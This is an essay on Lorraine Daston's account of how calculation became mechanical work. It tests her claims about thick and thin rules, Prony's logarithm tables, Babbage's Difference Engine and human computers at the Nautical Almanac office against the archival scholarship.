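# Lorraine Daston on the history of algorithms, human computers and mechanical calculation

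## Daston's question and her account of arithmetic before machines

Lorraine Daston, born in 1951, is an American historian of science who directed the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin from 1995 to 2019. She has mostly written about ideas that now look too obvious to have a history, such as probability, objectivity and the rule. She called this "the history of the self-evident" in *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, an interview with Gross (2020). Since the 1990s she has returned on and off to the question of how calculation, once a demanding intellectual skill, became work that employers could give to low-paid workers and then to machines.

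Daston has worked on this question in three texts. The essay "Enlightenment Calculations" (1994) deals with the logarithm tables that the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution, and with where calculation ranked among the powers of the mind. A lecture she gave in November 2017, which the German Historical Institute in Washington published the following spring, covers the offices where people calculated in bulk, at first by hand and later beside machines. The book *Rules: A Short History of What We Live By* (2022) adds the earlier history. It grew out of a group project on Cold War strategists, who wanted rules so definite that they would execute themselves. Daston told Desai-Geller, in *What Are Rules For?*, that she kept going further back from there until she reached the sixth century. Chapter 4 covers arithmetic before calculating machines, and chapter 5 covers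 the machines.

Daston's lecture *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* opens with a schoolroom that could be in a Babylonian scribe's house, Song dynasty China, fourteenth-century France or nineteenth-century Prussia. In each, pupils learn to read, write and calculate. Historians have written rich histories of reading and writing, she says, but barely the rudiments of a history of calculation. This is odd, because calculation may well have come first. Many of the earliest surviving texts in Sumerian and other ancient languages look like merchants' receipts (five barrels of wine, twenty-two sheepskins), so people seem to have started writing to keep track of their sums. Reading and writing then flourished through print and the internet, while mental arithmetic has almost disappeared, even from classrooms.

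"Barely the rudiments" is perhaps a little strong. Scholars have argued about Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics since the 1870s, and the historian of mathematics Høyrup (2018) reviews much of that debate in *When is the algorithm concept pertinent*. But the debate was mostly about what kind of mathematics the old texts contain. Daston asks about calculation as something people did, and about how much thought others believed it took.

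### Thick rules and thin rules

Her answer starts with the word "rule". Heron recounts in *Critique of Pure Mindlessness* that the Greek word *kanon* comes from the name of a giant Mediterranean cane whose stalks were straight enough to measure with. It came to mean a tool for measuring and calculating, a model to imitate, or a law. The sculptor Polykleitos's statue of a spear bearer was a rule in the second sense, because later artists took their outlines from it. Today "rule" still covers measuring tools and laws but mostly not models, although in the mid-eighteenth century the French *Encyclopédie* could still illustrate the word with the life of Christ, "the rule or model for Christians". In *Rules*, Daston thinks that people, including children, still learn from models.

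Her other distinction is between thick and thin rules. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions, and its user must exercise judgement. A thin rule has no such aids, and its user applies it the same way every time. Saint Benedict's rule for monks is thick because it allows each monk one cup of wine a day but lets the superior grant more if the work or the summer heat requires it. A computer program can be enormous and still be thin, because its author assumes that every case will be of a kind already foreseen. Daston treats thick and thin as the ends of a spectrum, separate from whether a rule is flexible or rigid in application and whether it is general or specific in scope.

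Broadly, Daston's book describes how thick rules gave way to thin ones, and how the algorithm became the model for rules in general in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Arithmetic does not fit neatly into this history. Daston told Gross that the rules of arithmetic are "the ur-algorithmic rules" and a tiny minority of all rules, which would make arithmetic an early exception, with thin rules at a time when most were thick. But in chapter 4 she argues that even the old algorithms were "thick rules in disguise", as Rob Lucas quotes her in New Left Review.

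### What an algorithm was

The word "algorithm" comes from the name of Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Persian mathematician who wrote a treatise on calculating with Indian numerals. The oldest surviving manuscript of its twelfth-century Latin translation begins "Dixit Algorizmi" ("thus spoke al-Khwarizmi"). His name became a word for calculation with those numerals and later for arithmetic more generally, as Daston explains in a passage from her book reprinted in a seminar handout, AlICe Lab's *Rules, A Short History Of What We Live By* (2024). Høyrup dates the older meaning from the early thirteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. The earliest trace he found of something like the modern meaning is in a French dictionary of 1873, which defines *algorithme* as a procedure of calculation.

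Today an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure definite enough for someone to follow without judgement. Babylonian scribes and Italian schoolmasters had no word for this and spoke of rules or procedures. Historians began using "algorithm" for such texts only after the computer scientist Donald Knuth applied it to Babylonian tablets in 1972. So when Daston writes about premodern algorithms, she is using a modern word for old procedures. The word can lead readers to assume that a pupil could follow those procedures without judgement, which is in dispute.

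### Learning a rule through its cases

Daston argues in chapter 4 that for most of their history, algorithms were found mainly in classrooms, in textbooks written on clay, papyrus, palm leaves, bamboo or paper. One example is the rule of three, which generations of merchants learned. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 3 yards of cloth cost 12 shillings and a pupil must find the cost of 5 yards. The pupil writes down 3, 12 and 5 in that order, multiplies the second number by the third to get 60, and divides by the first to get the answer, 20 shillings.

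In modern notation, if a quantity *a* costs *b*, then a quantity *c* costs

*x* = *b* × *c* ÷ *a*.

The letters stand for any numbers, so one line covers every problem of the type. A teacher without algebra could not write such a line, and set another problem instead. Daston's own example, which Heron quotes, is from the fifteenth century: if 3 Avignon florins are worth 2 royal francs, how much are 20 florins worth? The steps are the same (2 × 20 ÷ 3, or 13⅓ francs), but the problem is about currency instead of cloth. The mathematics magazine Plus describes a pupil in Georgian England, James Stenning, who copied some of his examples from a popular textbook, Cocker's *Arithmetic*; in one problem of this type, the answer is 12 × 6 ÷ 4, or 18 shillings. Michael of Rhodes, a fifteenth-century mariner in Venetian service, needed the rule three times in one problem about the price of 315 pounds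 of pepper. The third time, according to IMSS's *Mathematics*, he multiplied 440 by 32 and divided the result, 14,080, by 800.

A pupil who has worked through enough of these problems sees the next one as another of the same kind. This is what Daston means by generality without algebra. The pupil reasons by analogy from one particular case to another, which she compares to natural history, where a single well-chosen specimen can stand for a whole genus. She also distinguishes learning by rote, which leaves the material inert, from learning by heart, as a musician learns a sonata, repeating it until its likeness to other pieces becomes plain. Problems learned by heart give the pupil something to compare new ones with.

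Mathematicians of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries wanted another sort of generality. Moritz Pasch and David Hilbert tried to free geometry from any dependence on particular figures or physical meanings, and by their standards even Euclid's procedure for finding the largest number that divides two others looks narrow. Daston replies that those standards served to secure the consistency and rigour of mathematics. The old textbook writers were trying to solve problems and train people to solve them, so she says one should ask what sort of generality suits that job. This seems right, but it leaves open how much judgement the job took.

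Some of it certainly went into choosing the rule. The rule of three handles one type of problem, as Plus points out, and other types had their own rules, such as the rule of three inverse, the double rule of three and the rule of fellowship. Suppose (another invented case) that 4 workers need 6 days for a job, and a pupil has to find how long 8 workers need. Putting 4, 6 and 8 through the ordinary rule gives 12 days, but the answer is 3. Nothing in the steps reveals the mistake, so the pupil has to notice that more workers means fewer days. Pupils learned to notice such things from examples. Once they had picked the right rule, the steps never varied, and Schwartz calls the rule of three a "rote procedure" in *He Advanced Him 200 Lambs of Gold*, a study of a medieval commercial arithmetic.

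### How thick was the old arithmetic?

Knuth supported the thin reading by pointing out that Babylonian scribes sometimes multiplied by a factor even when the factor was 1. Nobody bothers to do that when thinking only about the problem in hand, so he concluded that the scribes were following a general procedure and used the numbers only to help explain it. Høyrup, who reports this argument, also gives a case that points the other way. In one tablet, a procedure for a simpler problem appears inside a harder one, and the calculator leaves out a doubling and a halving because they would cancel. This shows that the calculator understood the steps and was adapting them.

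Høyrup's best example is later. The Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin taught the extraction of square roots through worked examples, and two modern authors, Aydin and Nuh, tried his method on the number 331,781. The first digit of the root is 5, since 5² is 25 and 25 fits into 33. To find the second digit, a pupil who follows Stevin's example literally divides the remainder, 817, by 100 and gets 8. That is too big, because the full divisor is then 108, and 8 × 108 is 864. Aydin and Nuh concluded that the technique was flawed. Høyrup replies that Stevin would have expected the pupil to drop to 7, which works because 7 × 107 is 749. (The root is a little over 576.) The method is an especially clear example of a thick rule, since it seems flawed only if one reads a worked example as a complete set of instructions.

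Daston's account of pupils moving from case to case seems to fit some traditions much better than others. In the *Nine Chapters*, a classic of ancient Chinese mathematics, the rule often comes first, in abstract form, and the examples follow. One chapter gives a procedure for dividing a total in fixed proportions, then applies it to shares by rank, payments by consumption and customs duties. Høyrup concludes that "algorithmic" is a fair description of ancient Chinese and Sanskrit mathematics, but a poor one of Old Babylonian mathematics and the commercial arithmetic of medieval Italy. He published this four years before *Rules*, so it isn't a criticism of the book.

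Reviewers have mostly accepted Daston's account of arithmetic. Heron repeats without objection that algorithms were originally thick, and Colin Burrow in the London Review of Books reports that early modern students might learn from series of examples instead of a formula. Jansen (2024), in *Rules and Rivals*, stresses that on Daston's account the thinning required a definite intervention in the late eighteenth century and did not happen gradually. Kremer (2024), in *Life between Rules and Particulars*, welcomes the book as a "careful yet audacious" return to grand narratives.

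Critics doubt Daston's grand narrative, and some of their doubts apply to her account of arithmetic. The legal historian Kunal Parker, writing in Jotwell, objects that thick rules needed a uniform world too. An abbot or a master craftsman could teach by example because the learners shared his background, while thin rules could be used across different places. The rule of three tends to support him. The same multiplication and division served for Avignon florins, Venetian pepper and English shillings, and only the stock of examples changed from place to place. Lucas worries instead that the unity of "rule" in the book rests almost entirely on etymology, and that words with a common root need not refer to connected things. This seems a stronger objection to grouping arithmetic with laws about luxury clothing than to grouping it with statues and abbots, since the florin problem and the spear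 bearer do teach their learners in a similar way. Lucas and Burrow also point out that mathematics never stopped using models. Economists and biologists routinely build them, and Burrow thinks such models, which give rough guidance and change with new data, are closer to the old canon than Daston allows.

Daston herself qualifies the contrast between premodern and modern rules. In a passage that Parker quotes, she writes that history justifies it "but only partially", since thin rules appear wherever people manage to create predictable conditions. She told Desai-Geller that the pandemic, which upset so many settled rules within a week, had made her doubt the familiar story of a march towards modernity. Arithmetic fits this qualified version of the contrast better than the strict one. Numbers are about as predictable as anything people deal with, so one would expect arithmetic to have thin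 rules early, with thick rules in the teaching and in the choice of method.

### Mechanical before machines

Daston's central claim is that around 1800 rules became mechanical "before they could be executed by machines", as she put it in a lecture that Active Archives transcribed. The word "mechanical" had long been disparaging. In the Middle Ages it distinguished practical handiwork from the liberal arts, Shakespeare wrote of "rude mechanicals", and by the eighteenth century "merely mechanical" meant work that supposedly took no thought, whether or not a machine was involved. In the early nineteenth century people began to describe calculation in this way. Calculating machines had existed since the seventeenth century, but they worked so badly that Pascal, who invented one of them, advised users to check its results by hand.

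Daston writes that "it was the division of labour, not the machines, that made the algorithms mechanical", in a sentence that New Left Review quotes. Observatories, and then Prony with his tables, divided long calculations into small steps for assistants who knew only elementary arithmetic. The steps themselves need not have been any more rigid than Stenning's multiplication and division. But Stenning had to recognise what sort of problem he was looking at, and the assistants did not, because their supervisors had already sorted the problems and prescribed the method in full detail. Daston calls the rules of these human computers, people employed to calculate, "genuinely thin", in a passage that AlICe Lab reprints. Machines took over nearly all of this work only in the last quarter of the twentieth century, roughly 150 years after people had started calling it mechanical.

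## Prony's logarithm tables and Babbage's plan for a machine

Prony's tables were a by-product of the metric system. In 1791 French legislators defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator. The reformers wanted angles to be decimal too, and divided the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90. Existing tables of sines and tangents used the old degrees, so surveyors with instruments marked in the new degrees needed new tables. According to Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, the reformers also hoped publishing such tables would help the metric system spread.

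Prony ran the Bureau du cadastre, an office founded in 1791 to make the land tax fair. He later recalled that the government had asked him for "the greatest and most imposing monument of computation ever made, or even conceived". But the idea may have been Prony's own. Peaucelle (2012), in *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*, cites a report of December 1793 in which Prony was already proposing the tables, five months before he received the order to print 10,000 copies. Peaucelle suspects that Prony turned to logarithms because nobody knew how to calculate the net income from a piece of land, which the tax required.

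A logarithm table lets its user add instead of multiply and subtract instead of divide. To multiply 37 by 59, the user looks up their logarithms, 1.56820 and 1.77085, adds them to get 3.33905, and finds the number with that logarithm, 2,183. This saves little work here, but astronomers and surveyors often had to multiply numbers of seven digits or more. Prony planned logarithms for every whole number up to 200,000, most of them to 14 decimal places, as well as sines and the logarithms of sines and tangents. The results fill 17 large volumes, in two handwritten copies.

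### The method of differences

Working out each of these logarithms separately would have taken far too long, so Prony used the method of differences. The method is easiest to understand with a simple formula such as *x*² + *x* + 41.

| *x* | *x*² + *x* + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | |
| 4 | 61 | | |

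The first differences are the gaps between neighbouring values, and the second differences are the gaps between those gaps. Here the second difference is always 2. To continue the table, one adds 2 to the last first difference, 8, to get 10, and then adds 10 to 61 to get 71, which equals 5² + 5 + 41. Someone who has never seen the formula can extend the table indefinitely this way.

Logarithms are harder to tabulate this way, because their differences never become constant. But over a short stretch the sixth difference changes so little that one can treat it as constant. Prony's staff first worked out the logarithms of the numbers up to 10,000 individually. Beyond that they needed starting values only every 200 numbers, and these took almost no work to find. For example, 10,200 is 100 × 102, so its logarithm is 2 plus the logarithm of 102, which they already had. The mathematicians used formulas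 to find the first six differences at each starting value. A human computer then filled in the numbers up to the next starting value by addition and subtraction.

Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so the human computer subtracted the second difference from the first, then added the result to the logarithm. From 10,000 to 10,001, for example, the logarithm rises by about 0.0000434273, and from 10,001 to 10,002 by only 0.0000434229. On the printed forms that Roegel reproduces, the column for first differences is headed "Addit" and the columns for higher differences "Soust", short for the French words for adding and subtracting.

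The trouble with the method is that small errors grow. Suppose that the second difference really is constant, but the sheet gives it too large by *e*. The first difference is then right at the first step, too large by *e* at the second, by 2*e* at the third, and by 199*e* at the 200th. Every one of these errors goes into the running total, which after 200 steps is wrong by

*e* × (1 + 2 + … + 199) = 19,900*e*.

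An error in the third difference is multiplied by 1,313,400. This is why the sheets gave the logarithms to 14 places but the first differences to 16 and the second differences to 18. An error of one unit in the 18th place of the second difference changed the last logarithm by about two units in the 14th place, which did little harm because Prony wanted only 12 correct places.

### The pin factory

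Daston begins the story with pin-making, which the engineer Jean-Rodolphe Perronet studied among workers in Normandy. His material reached Adam Smith through the *Encyclopédie* and related works. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that ten workers dividing the job could make 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained man on his own might not make one. Prony, Perronet's protégé, read Smith and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

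On this account, Prony arranged his staff in three tiers. At the top, a few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Below them, seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into numbers for the sheets. At the bottom, seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, all in duplicate so that supervisors could catch mistakes. They all worked with quill pens and no machines, but Prony called the methods "purely mechanical", in the old sense of the word. He noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of the most limited intelligence, who led "an automatic existence, so to speak".

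Most of this comes from Prony himself, who wasn't a very reliable witness. His report of 1801 mentions the division of labour but not Smith, as Roegel points out. The story about Smith doesn't appear until the 1820s, when Prony wrote that he had come across the book in an antiquarian bookshop and opened it by chance at the chapter on pins. He also wrote that his lectures at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea, but the school didn't exist at the time he was describing. The reported size of his workforce also grew over the years. The astronomer Lalande put it at fifteen in 1795, while Prony gave sixty or eighty in 1801 and 150 to 200 in 1832.

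### What the archives show

Roegel concludes from the office's salary lists that there were probably never more than 20 to 25 human computers working on the tables at once. Peaucelle counts eight mathematicians and fifteen human computers for the first calculation. He also mentions an undated list on which Prony named 58 people who had worked on the tables, so the figure of sixty may have started as a count of everyone who ever took part. The figure of 1,000 operations a day is better supported. In 1795 a human computer, Louis Saget, asked for a raise, saying he produced 200 logarithms a day. Each took about five additions, which makes about 1,000 additions a day.

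The comparison with pins is also loose. In Smith's factory each worker did a different job, whereas Prony's human computers nearly all did the same job on different stretches of the table. The real division of labor was between the people who prepared the sheets and the people who filled them in.

Many later writers add that the workers were hairdressers who had lost their jobs when the Revolution changed the fashion in hair. Roegel traces this claim to an 1824 lecture by Charles Dupin, a friend of Prony's. He accepts that some of the workers were former hairdressers, but perhaps only two or three. Daston doesn't mention hairdressers when she describes the workforce in her lecture.

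The two archival studies disagree about when the tables were calculated and why they were calculated twice. Daston dates the start of the project to 1791. Roegel thinks that the work began in 1793 and ended around the middle of 1796, with two sections of staff calculating everything independently. In Peaucelle's chronology, the human computers filled in the first set of tables between August 1794 and March 1795. That spring the office also produced a short seven-place table for students, which turned out to be full of mistakes, some in the third or fourth decimal place, and a rival table was much better. Prony then had the great tables recalculated, starting in November 1795, and his staff compared and corrected the two versions until February 1798. Forty-five of his 75 employees took part, including sixteen geographers who had come to Paris to survey the city. If this chronology is right,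 the second calculation was more a later correction than a planned safeguard.

The manuscripts are not quite conclusive. Roegel found a sheet that a human computer named Ferat had signed and dated 17 March 1796, and Peaucelle identifies Ferat as one of the geographers, which fits a second calculation. But Ferat also signed sheets in the other copy, which Peaucelle takes to be the earlier one. Those sheets could be replacements, since the staff sometimes pasted a whole new page over a bad one. The two rounds of work may also have overlapped more than Peaucelle's dates suggest.

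The recalculation sharply reduced Prony's productivity. Peaucelle estimates that the whole project yielded about 20 values per person per day. Henry Briggs had managed about 19 a day for his table of 1624, and Adriaan Vlacq almost 65 for his of 1633. The comparison with Vlacq is a little unfair to Prony, because Vlacq gave only ten decimals, but there is no sign of a gain like the one Smith described for pins.

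The work was also probably less mindless than Prony said. When the army wanted to take some of his staff in December 1795, he replied that men with their talent were extremely hard to find and that newcomers needed several months of training. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but he can hardly have fully believed both this and his later remark about limited intelligence. The sheets contain puzzling decisions as well as slips in carrying. The engineer Lefort, who examined them in the 1850s, found that somebody had made arbitrary corrections near the end of some stretches to stop errors from building up. Roegel concludes that Prony left much unspecified, even though his human computers only had to add and subtract. So "mechanical", in that old sense, doesn't describe everything they did, and their rules look somewhat thicker than Daston's phrase "genuinely thin" suggests.

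### Why the tables stayed in manuscript

The printer Firmin Didot agreed in 1794 to print the tables, and by the end of 1795 he had set 527 pages. The government was paying him in assignats, a paper currency that was losing nearly all its value, and he stopped after receiving only about a third of what the contract was worth. Roegel treats the collapse of the currency as the main reason the tables never appeared. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, calls the financial crisis a good cover for the errors. Prony had doubled the length of the book by insisting on printing the differences, and in 1795 he had no correct figures to give the printer. By the time he had them, in 1798, he had lost his political support. The lack of money is well documented. Peaucelle infers the cover-up, but the long recalculation makes it believable.

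In 1819 the British government offered to share the cost of printing the tables. The talks failed in 1824, probably because the price had gone up and because the British didn't want decimal degrees. The French army's geographical service published an extract, shortened to eight decimal places, in 1891.

This evidence matters more for some of Daston's claims than for others. She writes that in Prony's project "computation met modern manufacturing methods". The size and organisation of the workforce matter for that claim, and about twenty people doing the same sums side by side are a rather weak example. Her claim that the division of labour made the rules thin depends on what the workers did at their desks. The printed forms support it, but the arbitrary corrections do not. Her argument that people came to see calculation as work that took no thought requires only that Prony said so and that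 influential readers believed him. Charles Babbage, the most important of these readers, based his fullest description of the project on a short notice printed in 1820, and he seems not to have looked at the manuscripts until some years after he first cited them.

### Babbage's inference

Babbage was an English mathematician who also wrote on political economy. In an 1822 open letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, he suggested that a machine for calculating tables could replace Prony's lowest tier, so that people would only have to copy down its figures. Ten years later, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, he used Prony's tables as his main proof that the division of labour works for mental as well as physical tasks. He wrote that the labour of the lowest tier "may almost be termed mechanical". Daston reads him as moving from there to literal machines,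 reasoning that if workers could do these sums reliably without thinking, a device that cannot think could do them too.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Most people recognise a friend's face without effort or schooling, yet nobody in 1832 could have built a machine to do it. Repeated addition suits a machine because one can specify every step in advance and build wheels to carry it out, regardless of how intelligent the people who used to do it were. Pascal had shown this in the 1640s, though his machine was not very reliable. So Prony's remark about intelligence probably made Babbage's plan more persuasive but did little to show that it would work. If Babbage had known about the recalculation, he could have made the better argument that people were bad at this work and a machine might be good at it.

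Daston says the idea of the Difference Engine was "hatched" from Prony's example. Roegel says more cautiously that Babbage wanted error-free tables anyway, and that Prony's methods either influenced his ideas directly or at least fitted them well.

Babbage's book also has an economic argument, which suits Prony's office better than Smith's does. Smith had stressed that workers who stick to one task become quicker at it and lose no time in switching. Babbage added that an employer who has one person do a whole job must pay for the skill that the hardest part requires, even during the easy parts. Splitting the job up lets the employer pay for each step at its own rate. By Roegel's figures, a section head at the Bureau du cadastre earned 7,500 francs a year in the winter of 1795–96, and a human computer earned 3,750. Every hour of addition would have cost twice as much if section heads had done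 it. This saving doesn't require the human computers to specialise among themselves, which they hardly did. A machine would increase the saving if it cost less than the wages it replaced.

### The Difference Engine

The Difference Engine was to hold each number on a column of wheels, with one wheel for each digit. For *x*² + *x* + 41, an operator would set the value column to 41 and the columns for the first and second differences to 2. In each cycle the machine would add the first difference to the value and the second difference to the first. After one cycle the columns would read 43, 4 and 2, after two cycles they would read 47, 6 and 2, and so on down the table.

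The machine would only add. To subtract 17 from 61, a ten-digit machine would add 9,999,999,983. The sum is 10,000,000,044, but the machine has no eleventh wheel to hold the leading 1, so the column shows 44, the right answer.

Babbage also eliminated a small decision that Prony's workers had to make, which was how to round. Their columns had different numbers of decimals, so they had to round a difference before combining it with the next column. Babbage gave all his columns the same number, so the engine needed a thinner rule than the human computers had followed. It still needed mathematicians to choose the formula, as Prony's top tier had done, and people to turn the formula into starting numbers. Prony's middle tier had done that second job, and Daston sees in that tier the beginnings of what she calls analytical intelligence.

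Babbage wanted the engine to print its results as well as calculate them, which would have removed typesetting as another source of mistakes. On a surviving printed page of Prony's sines, Peaucelle counted 13 typesetting errors in about 7,700 digits. At that rate, the complete tables would have had around 20,000 errors.

Babbage never completed the engine. Joseph Clement, the engineer he employed, had assembled a working section by 1832, but the two men then fell out. Daston describes the machine as a party entertainment, and the Analytical Engine, Babbage's later design for a general-purpose calculating machine, as a dream. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished building a full-size difference engine from his later drawings. Long before that, other people's difference engines had produced a few tables, though never fully automatically, and the first electronic computers had used the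 method of differences to check old tables and make new ones.

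## Human computers and the arrival of calculating machines

Babbage's engine changed very little in the places that did the most arithmetic. Observatories, insurers, railways and census offices, whose work Daston calls Big Calculation, kept hiring people to calculate and had to decide how to divide the work among them. Daston follows these decisions mainly through the *Nautical Almanac*, the British government's yearly tables of the Sun, Moon, planets and stars, which sailors used to find their position at sea.

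### From home to office

Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, published the first almanac, for the year 1767. His observatory at Greenwich had too few staff to calculate it, so he paid people around Britain to do the work at home. He sent them printed forms and written instructions, called precepts, giving the order of the steps and the book of tables, out of fourteen, to use at each one. Two human computers each calculated the same month of results, and a third person compared them.

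Daston likens early computing for the Nautical Almanac to cottage weaving. Maskelyne paid by the piece, and each human computer worked out a whole month of Moon positions or tide predictions, often with help from family. Mary Edwards did this work from the 1780s to 1815. William Dunkin, a former miner, did it from his home in Truro until 1831, when the almanac got its own office in London. He was the only home worker to move there, and for the rest of his life he regretted losing his home and independence.

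Edwin Dunkin started work at the Greenwich observatory in August 1838, aged seventeen, under the Astronomer Royal George Airy. At eight in the morning he sat down on a high chair with a huge book of printed forms for calculating the positions of Mercury. The senior human computer gave him very little instruction, and his hand shook as he made the first entries. He grew calmer after studying the worked examples in the tables, and by eight in the evening older colleagues were praising his progress. The forms fixed the order of the steps, but Dunkin learned to use them from examples, much as earlier pupils had learned the rule of three.

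Airy cut the working day from eleven hours to eight the same year. His young human computers also took turns observing at night. Many soon left, but a few did very well, including Edwin Dunkin, who became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

The American almanac office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was much more relaxed. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, who worked there as a young man, recalled that the staff were supposed to come in for five hours a day but worked where and when they liked, as long as they finished on time. His colleague Chauncey Wright, a philosopher, did a year's calculations in two or three months by working late into the night, smoking cigars.

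Daston places Airy's office between this one and Prony's. She told Gross that printed forms had allowed Greenwich to use cheap schoolboys since the eighteenth century, which makes the place sound like a small factory. She is more careful in her lecture, where she says that the division of labour under Airy was loose and the work was not yet mechanical in either sense of the word. Dunkin's first day fits the lecture better, because he did every step for his planet himself. A printed form with a fixed sequence of steps was evidently not enough to turn calculation into factory work.

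### Why machines came late

The Arithmometer was the first commercially successful calculating machine. Charles Thomas de Colmar, who ran a French insurance company, patented it in 1820. The user sets a number with sliders, and each turn of a handle adds that number to a total on a row of dials. To multiply 37 by 25, the user sets 37 and turns the handle five times, which gives 185. The user then shifts the dials one place and turns the handle twice more, which adds 740 to give 925.

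Thomas sold only about 500 of these machines between 1821 and 1865. Johnston (1997), in *Making the arithmometer count*, found no sign that Thomas promoted the machine for more than twenty years after its launch. When he took it up again he kept redesigning it, and the part that carries tens went through at least five versions. The machines were expensive because workers built each one by hand. The engineer Henry Brunel paid £12 for one in 1866. He later traced wrong answers in one machine to a worn carrying mechanism that failed only when the dials were in a certain position.

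Total sales had reached about 1,500 by 1878. Daston says about 18,000 were in use worldwide by 1910, which would have required sales of more than 500 a year, five times the rate of the late 1870s. Her figure probably includes the copies that German and British firms had begun to make.

Daston suggests that calculating machines may have increased the number of people who calculated for a living, since they made it practical to take on larger jobs. The Prudential insurance company's revaluation of all its policies in 1877 is good evidence for this. The company used 24 Arithmometers and 300 clerks to revalue about 2.5 million policies. According to Johnston, they carried out 4.6 million calculations in six months, or roughly 100 per clerk per working day. Twelve machines needed repairs in a single month, and the company typically checked the results of one machine on another. Its secretary said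 the job would have been impossible without the machines.

### Dividing up the Moon

The British almanac office adopted machines late and was tiny by comparison. Leslie Comrie, a New Zealand astronomer who became deputy superintendent in 1926 and superintendent in 1930, recalled a staff of twelve in a 1948 interview, *From Pukekohe to the Nautical Almanac*. Daston writes that machines arrived there around 1930. But Sadler, who joined Comrie's staff that year and later succeeded him, says in his memoir, *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (2008), that the office probably had an adding machine before 1923.

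One of the office's heavier jobs was to work out where the Moon would be each time it crossed the Greenwich meridian. The staff already had the Moon's position for every noon and midnight. A human computer used these positions to work out the time of the crossing, then the Moon's position at that time. Finally, the computer checked the column of differences, where a mistake shows up as a sudden jump.

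Comrie told the Admiralty that his office used to give this whole job to one man, W. F. Doaken, with the words "Do the Moon Transit", and get the printer's copy back four or five months later. Sadler, who had just left Cambridge with a first in mathematics, made many errors when he did the job in his early days at the office. By 1933 Comrie had divided it among six or seven people, who followed 100 to 120 sets of instructions.

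Sadler describes how the junior staff, most of them young women, did this work. A packet of forms usually had 61 sheets and covered a year, with numbered lines across every sheet. The instruction for a line might be to multiply line 7 by line 10. A junior would usually fill in one line for the entire year, put the packet on the supervisor's desk and ask, "What do I do next?" These rules were far thinner than Edwin Dunkin's. But some of this arithmetic needed no machine, and Sadler came to think that most of the women could have learned to do a whole interpolation and write down only the answer. So managers' choices were part of the reason the work was divided so finely.

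Comrie estimated that preparing the work for the machines and their operators took up 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation. He had a motive to make the planning sound hard, since he was explaining to the Admiralty why the almanac was a year behind schedule and, as Sadler recalls, was constantly fighting for more staff. But the estimate seems believable, because somebody had to write the 100 or so sets of instructions.

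### What the punched cards cost

The most ambitious change involved Hollerith machines, which punched cards, sorted them and added up the numbers on them. The Moon departs from a regular path in many small cycles, and the astronomer Ernest Brown had published a table for each cycle. To find the Moon's position, a human computer looked up one value in each table and added the values. Comrie had each table punched onto its own pack of cards. For every half-day, an operator took the next card from each pack, and a machine added up their values and printed the total. The cards then went back to their packs for reuse.

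A proposal of May 1928 put the cost at £607: £264 for hiring the machines, £100 for cards, £234 for wages and £9 for electricity. The old method cost £500 a year. Daston attributes the proposal to Superintendent Comrie, but Philip Cowell still held that post and Comrie was his deputy. She also gives the number of cards needed to hold twelve million figures first as 10,000 and then as 300,000. Only the second can be right, because it means 40 figures per card, which fits a card with 45 columns. With 10,000 cards, each would have had to hold 1,200 figures.

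Daston uses the £607 to show that machines at first cost more than the methods they replaced. This is true of the first year, but the office could use the same cards for many years of the almanac, since they supplied the main part of the Moon's motion for every year from 1935 to 2000. In a 1932 passage reproduced in Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie*, Comrie reported that the project had used half a million cards and cost less than £1,500, when the same work by hand would have cost at least £6,000. Daston also reports the office's more modest claim that its new methods as a whole were at least 20 per cent cheaper.

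### "First organize, then mechanize"

Georges Bolle faced similar problems as head of accounting at the Paris-Lyon-Méditerranée railway, which used Hollerith machines to track freight and rolling stock. In a 1929 article he called the savings "really incalculable", provided that someone had thought through every detail first. His motto was "First organize, then mechanize". He considered how to fill all 45 columns of a card and how to number the types of freight, and he designed little pictures of the most common goods so that operators could code them faster.

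Bolle and Comrie shared a skill that Daston calls analytical intelligence. It meant breaking a large calculation into steps and giving each step to the person or machine that could do it most cheaply. It also meant changing the mathematics, because a method that suited a person with a pen often didn't suit a machine. An office with a machine to do the multiplying, for example, had less need of logarithms, so Comrie's office switched to a method of finding the planets' positions that needed a great deal of multiplication. This method also needed between 250,000 and 500,000 sines and cosines. Sadler recalls that the office got these mainly from outside workers, who did the interpolation in their heads and were paid by the piece, so the new machines had created more work for the kind of people Maskelyne had employed.

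### Why the offices hired women

From the late nineteenth century, women increasingly worked as human computers. Daston told Desai-Geller that more women were getting a higher education while few jobs would make full use of it, and that observatory directors wrote of paying women half as much for work that was twice as conscientious. Dorothea Klumpke, who had a doctorate in astronomy from the Sorbonne, ended up in charge of the human computers at the Paris Observatory.

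The almanac office recruited about half a dozen women by competitive examination in English, arithmetic, general knowledge and mathematics. Daston says civil service rules excluded married women, although the office's expert punched-card operator in 1930 was a Mrs Frayne, on the temporary staff. Pay was about 30 shillings a week each, judging by the Moon project's budget, which allowed £234 for a total of 36 months of work. Sadler started on £6 a week, four times as much, but he had a Cambridge degree and a more senior job, so the gap reflects rank as well as sex.

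Comrie thought women could be assistants too, but in 1931 he advised the Admiralty to keep the top two posts for men, "especially" because machines now did most of the calculating. He didn't explain his reasoning. Presumably he thought planning was now the difficult part and was a man's job.

### Did machines save mental effort?

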